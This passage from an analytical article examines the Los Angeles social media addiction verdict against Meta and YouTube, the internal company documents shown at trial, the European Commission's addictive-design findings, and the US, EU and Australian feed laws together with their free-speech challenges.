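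Meta had tried to stop the case before trial by arguing that infinite scroll only led Kaley to other people's content. In an order from the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl answered that a feature that drives someone to keep watching can itself cause harm, even if the content is harmful too. She left it to the jury to decide what had caused Kaley's problems.

The focus on features limits what the verdict can show about ranking. A newest-first feed can also scroll endlessly, play videos automatically and send notifications, so most of the lawyers' complaints would apply to it. Google had asked Kuhl to rule out any claim based on the "curated YouTube feeds" it showed Kaley. Kuhl refused on procedural grounds, because a California court can't use that kind of ruling to dispose of only part of a claim. The findings that Huamani and Ortutay report concern each platform's design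 or operation as a whole, not ranking specifically.

Kaley's own testimony is closer to the slot-machine argument. She told the jury that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received. An interval schedule could produce that kind of checking, but a teenager who badly wanted approval might do the same even if the likes arrived predictably.

### Other causes and the standard of proof

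In its defence, Meta offered other explanations for Kaley's difficulties, citing medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse at home. It also said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than a social network. According to its data, she had watched an average of about one minute a day of Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, since the feature launched in 2020.

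That figure is a problem for the claim that infinite scroll on YouTube harmed her. It is less of a problem for the claim about autoplay, which also runs on longer videos and which she said contributed to her addiction.

For negligence, a company's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm but need not be the sole cause (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The jury therefore didn't have to decide whether the plaintiff's home life or the apps did more damage. Jurors could accept everything the defence said about her childhood and still find against both companies. In a Californian civil case, jurors need only find a claim more likely true than not, and nine of the twelve must agree. Two jurors consistently sided with the companies on liability.

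The verdict can be right even if social media has no effect on the average teenager, and it doesn't show how many others were harmed in the same way. About 2,000 related lawsuits are pending, but they don't show how common such harm is among users, because the people who sue are those who believe they were harmed.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence for that finding, a higher standard than for negligence. The jury held Meta 70% responsible, so Meta's share of the $6 million total is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

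Kuhl denied both companies a new trial in June. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes her as finding "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley, regardless of the content on the platform. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). Meta told MediaPost that it expected to win because the plaintiff's theory tried to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* similarly argues that Kaley's lawyers avoided both protections by treating a service that carries speech as a defective product.

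The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case is much less relevant to feeds because it was about whether Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its apps and failed to protect children from predators.

### What the internal documents show

The Los Angeles jury saw documents about Meta's efforts to attract and keep young users. In one, an employee wrote that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. At the trial, lawyers also confronted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with old emails. In one from 2015, he set a goal of raising teenagers' time on the company's platforms by 12%, according to Macquarie University's *Zuckerberg borrows Big Tobacco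 playbook in landmark social media addiction trial*.

Michigan Public reports that Zuckerberg replied by asking why people would keep using a product they weren't enjoying. This argument from revealed preference treats continued use as evidence of enjoyment, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, people can keep returning to a product that wastes much of their time.

Most of the documents that mention drugs or slot machines come from a separate federal case in northern California, which hundreds of school districts and state attorneys general brought against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. The best known is a 2020 chat in which a Meta researcher wrote that "IG is a drug" and "We're basically pushers". The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) reports that the researcher thought users were bingeing so much that they could no longer feel reward. In *Unsealed Court Documents Show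 Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), the campaign group Tech Oversight Project says the chat also compares Instagram to slot machines.

The chat is good evidence that at least one researcher was worried. But it contains no measurements, and one line begins "Lol, I mean, all social media". The researcher may have been repeating the popular comparison rather than reporting a finding by Meta.

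A 2018 YouTube slide deck describes short videos as giving "a 'quick fix' of dopamine", but the deck is titled as a review of existing literature, so quoting it as YouTube's own finding would count the outside research twice. TikTok's documents mention a "slot machine effect", according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*. That could reflect an internal test or just be a familiar phrase. In a 2021 strategy document, TikTok employees wrote that compulsive use was "rampant" and that young users were particularly sensitive to social rewards.

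Quotations can also mislead because of what the lawyers leave out. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Norring (2026) quoted a YouTube document as "we aspire to create an app that is … addictive". The missing words might not matter, or they might change the meaning a great deal. POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms* (2025) reported that most documents cited in one large filing were incomplete, and some were snippets of longer conversations or had the senders' names blacked out. Meta and YouTube have both accused their opponents of cherry-picking.

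In 2018 Facebook surveyed 20,000 American users. According to the plaintiffs' brief, 3.1% had severe problems with their use of Facebook and 55% had mild ones, but the company published only the 3.1% figure, as an upper bound on "problematic use". The plaintiffs' lawyer Previn Warren calls this a lie.

Whether he's right depends on the definition. The published study counted people who felt a lack of control and also had trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of Facebook. If the 55% mostly reported something like staying on longer than they meant to, Facebook could reasonably leave them out of that category. But it would still have withheld the striking result that more than half of its users reported some difficulty. Even the lower figure amounts to 31 million people for every billion users.

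The document most relevant to reinforcement is a proposal from autumn 2018 that Facebook never carried out. Duffy describes it in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show*. The researchers suggested a public audit of features such as autoplay, notifications about likes and endless scroll, which they suspected could "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors" and leave people feeling dependent on checking Facebook. They wanted to identify and change the features responsible, while noting that Facebook addiction had no medical definition.

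The researchers considered inviting Tristan Harris to take part, but some employees worried that he might suggest changes the product teams wouldn't make. Another document contained a warning that the audit might reduce the company's engagement. Meta says its other research on the subject led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers.

The proposal shows that Facebook's researchers took the hypothesis seriously enough to want to test it. That matters for a negligence claim, which depends partly on what a company knew. The proposal doesn't show that the hypothesis was true. If the audit had gone ahead, there might now be better evidence for or against it.

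Other documents suggest that the companies often didn't know how their products affected people. In comments on a 2021 YouTube slide deck, someone asked how the company was measuring wellbeing and answered "we're not?" YouTube staff also wrote that they didn't know whether their break and bedtime reminders worked. According to the Tech Oversight Project's own summary, a 2018 Meta document linked Facebook use to lower wellbeing but also reported that the effect reversed when researchers followed people over time. The plaintiffs are unlikely to publicise that reversal, which is a reason to read the whole set of documents and not just the quotations.

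The states' case against Meta has gone to trial in Oakland, where the exhibits include a 2016 email that gives the company's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *The young ones are the best ones*.

### The European Commission's findings

The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It issued preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 February 2026 and against Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. In both cases it named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations.

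The Commission alleges that the companies failed to assess and reduce the risks of these features, so it doesn't have to prove that any particular user became addicted. This makes its task easier than Kaley's. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it argues that TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It makes a similar complaint about minors' use of Meta's apps at night in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

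In both cases the Commission relied on the companies' risk assessments and internal data, a review of the scientific literature, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The two press releases don't identify individual studies, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is.

The Commission also describes the mechanism fairly loosely, writing that TikTok "rewards" users with new content, which feeds the urge to scroll and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". The reward part sounds like reinforcement, while autopilot sounds more like Anderson and Wood's account of habit, in which cues matter more than rewards. Neither depends on the rewards being unpredictable. Night-time use is also an ambiguous sign, since TikTok may be keeping a teenager awake at 2am, or the teenager may have opened it because they can't sleep.

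| | TikTok | Instagram and Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Disable over time | Disable by default |
| Autoplay | Criticised, but not among the changes suggested | Disable by default |
| Breaks | Effective breaks, including at night | Effective breaks |
| Recommendations | Adapt the system | Make the system less engagement-oriented |

None of these changes amounts to a chronological feed. Meta could probably meet the demand on recommendations by giving more weight to survey answers or less to predicted viewing time. The demand for breaks is harder to assess, because sleep reminders increased late-night viewing on the Chinese video platform that tested them. The word "effective" may allow for this, but the companies would have to find out which breaks work.

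The Commission thinks the existing tools don't work because users can easily dismiss them and parental controls take time and skill to set up. Meta had defended similar tools in February, when its spokesperson Liza Crenshaw told Duffy that teenagers' accounts pause notifications overnight by default and that parents can limit use to as little as 15 minutes a day. Both descriptions may be accurate, since people can have strict controls available and not use them.

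TikTok called the findings against it "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*). Criticism has also come from outside the companies, in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and the announcement largely strategic and symbolic.

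Both companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply before it makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum fine would be almost $10 billion, based on its 2024 revenue of about $164 billion.

### What the feed laws require

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act is the broadest feed rule in force. Since August 2023, very large platforms have had to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts qualifies, but so does a list of the most popular videos in a country. Platforms only have to offer this option, so they can keep profiling as the default.

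Platforms can weaken such an option by making it hard to find or keep. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this, and on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court largely agreed with it. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling but returned users to the ranked feed when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. The court held that this broke the Act's ban on designs that interfere with people's free choices. It ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to preserve it, or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million. The order applied only to Dutch users, and Meta said it would appeal.

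The order dealt with a feature that probably matters a lot. In Facebook's 2014 test, the longer people's chronological setting lasted, the less they used the feed. However, the maximum penalty equals only about twenty minutes of Meta's 2024 revenue.

California's SB 976 covers only minors but goes further. Platforms may not show them an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised from their past behaviour, unless a parent gives verifiable consent. The law also sets a default limit of one hour a day, according to Stanciuc (2026), *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*. From 2027, platforms must assess whether each user is a minor, so adults will face some kind of age check too.

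Another part of SB 976 would have hidden like counts from minors by default, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked it in September 2025 on free-speech grounds. Likes are the reward with the best experimental evidence of an effect on behaviour, so the blocked provision was the part of the law most relevant to that research.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which became law in June 2024, similarly bans personalised feeds for under-18s without a parent's consent. It also bans notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6am. The ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Under the draft rules she published in September 2025, minors without consent would see posts from accounts they follow or otherwise choose, in a set order such as newest first.

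Australia's government announced a plan that, as Hutchinson describes it, would make feeds chronological by default and require users to opt in to algorithmic ranking. This is the plan closest to what supporters of chronological feeds want. Australia has barred under-16s from major social networks since December 2025, so the change would mainly affect older teenagers and adults.

| Rule | Users covered | Place of chronological order |
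|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Everyone on very large platforms | One way to provide an option without profiling |
| California's SB 976 | Under-18s | One permitted kind of feed until a parent consents to personalisation |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | The example given in the draft rules, until a parent consents |
| Australia's proposal | Social media users generally | The default |

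None of these rules would compel an adult to use a chronological feed. In California and New York, children must get a non-personalised feed unless a parent consents to a ranked one. The laws' effects could therefore vary widely with how many parents consent. They will change little if most parents approve the ranked feed as routinely as they accept terms of service.

Article 38 has been in force long enough to have measurable effects. But the Commission's release on Instagram and Facebook gives no figures for how many Europeans use the option without profiling, or for how using it affects them. A low figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because the option kept turning off automatically.

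The American state laws could be easier to evaluate, because they restrict feeds only for users under 18. Researchers could compare how people's use and wellbeing change at 18 in California and in a state without such a law. They would need the second state because other things also change at that age. The comparison would measure the effect of gaining access to a ranked feed, which Gauthier and colleagues found can differ from the effect of losing it.

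### Whether a ranked feed is speech

Meta, TikTok and YouTube challenged SB 976 under the First Amendment. They argued that choosing which posts to show is expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the US Supreme Court treated platforms' content moderation as protected expression. The majority expressly left open whether that protection covers feeds that "respond solely to how users act online".

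On 5 August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that moderation can be expressive, since a platform that removes posts encouraging self-harm is making a value judgement. But he saw a personalised feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his example, a platform shows someone cat videos because its model predicts that they will watch, not because its board likes cats.

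The distinction makes sense in principle but is hard to apply to real ranking systems. X multiplies its predictions by weights that people chose, penalises posts likely to attract reports, and discounts posts by strangers. Facebook demotes posts that it expects to make people angry. A feed that only reflected users' interests would not need these adjustments. They are partly judgements about what a good feed should contain, and they go into the same score as the predictions.

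Defenders of the law can answer that it restricts personalisation but leaves platforms free to exercise editorial judgement. As Stanciuc describes it, a platform could still demote hoaxes or promote reliable news in minors' feeds, provided it didn't use each minor's past behaviour to select posts for them. The companies could reply that tailoring is part of the message, since a bookseller who recommends different books to different customers is still exercising judgement.

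The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, bases its objection on teenagers' rights instead. In Mackey (2026), *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, it argues that recommended posts are other people's speech, and that the state shouldn't require a parent's permission for teenagers to receive them. It made this case to the Ninth Circuit in September with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. This argument doesn't depend on whether an algorithm expresses anything, so it would still apply if Davila's point about mirrors is correct.

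Teenagers could still search for posts and follow accounts under SB 976, so the law doesn't make any post unavailable. But people can't search for something they don't know exists, and ranking is especially good at helping users find unfamiliar accounts. The loss would be greatest for a teenager with an interest or problem that nobody around them shares, particularly if their parents would refuse consent. California's case is stronger if personalised feeds seriously harm minors, because courts tolerate larger burdens on speech when a law prevents a greater harm.

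Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win, so his ruling doesn't settle the constitutional question. An answer about personalisation might not decide the Los Angeles appeal either, because Kuhl rejected Meta's free-speech defence on the ground that endless scroll affects how people use an app whatever posts it contains. Unlike a limit on scrolling, which leaves the order of posts alone, a ban on personalisation changes which posts people see. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, who thinks the verdicts and new laws put the industry under "existential legal liability". He expects the companies to have to redesign their core products unless they win broadly on appeal.
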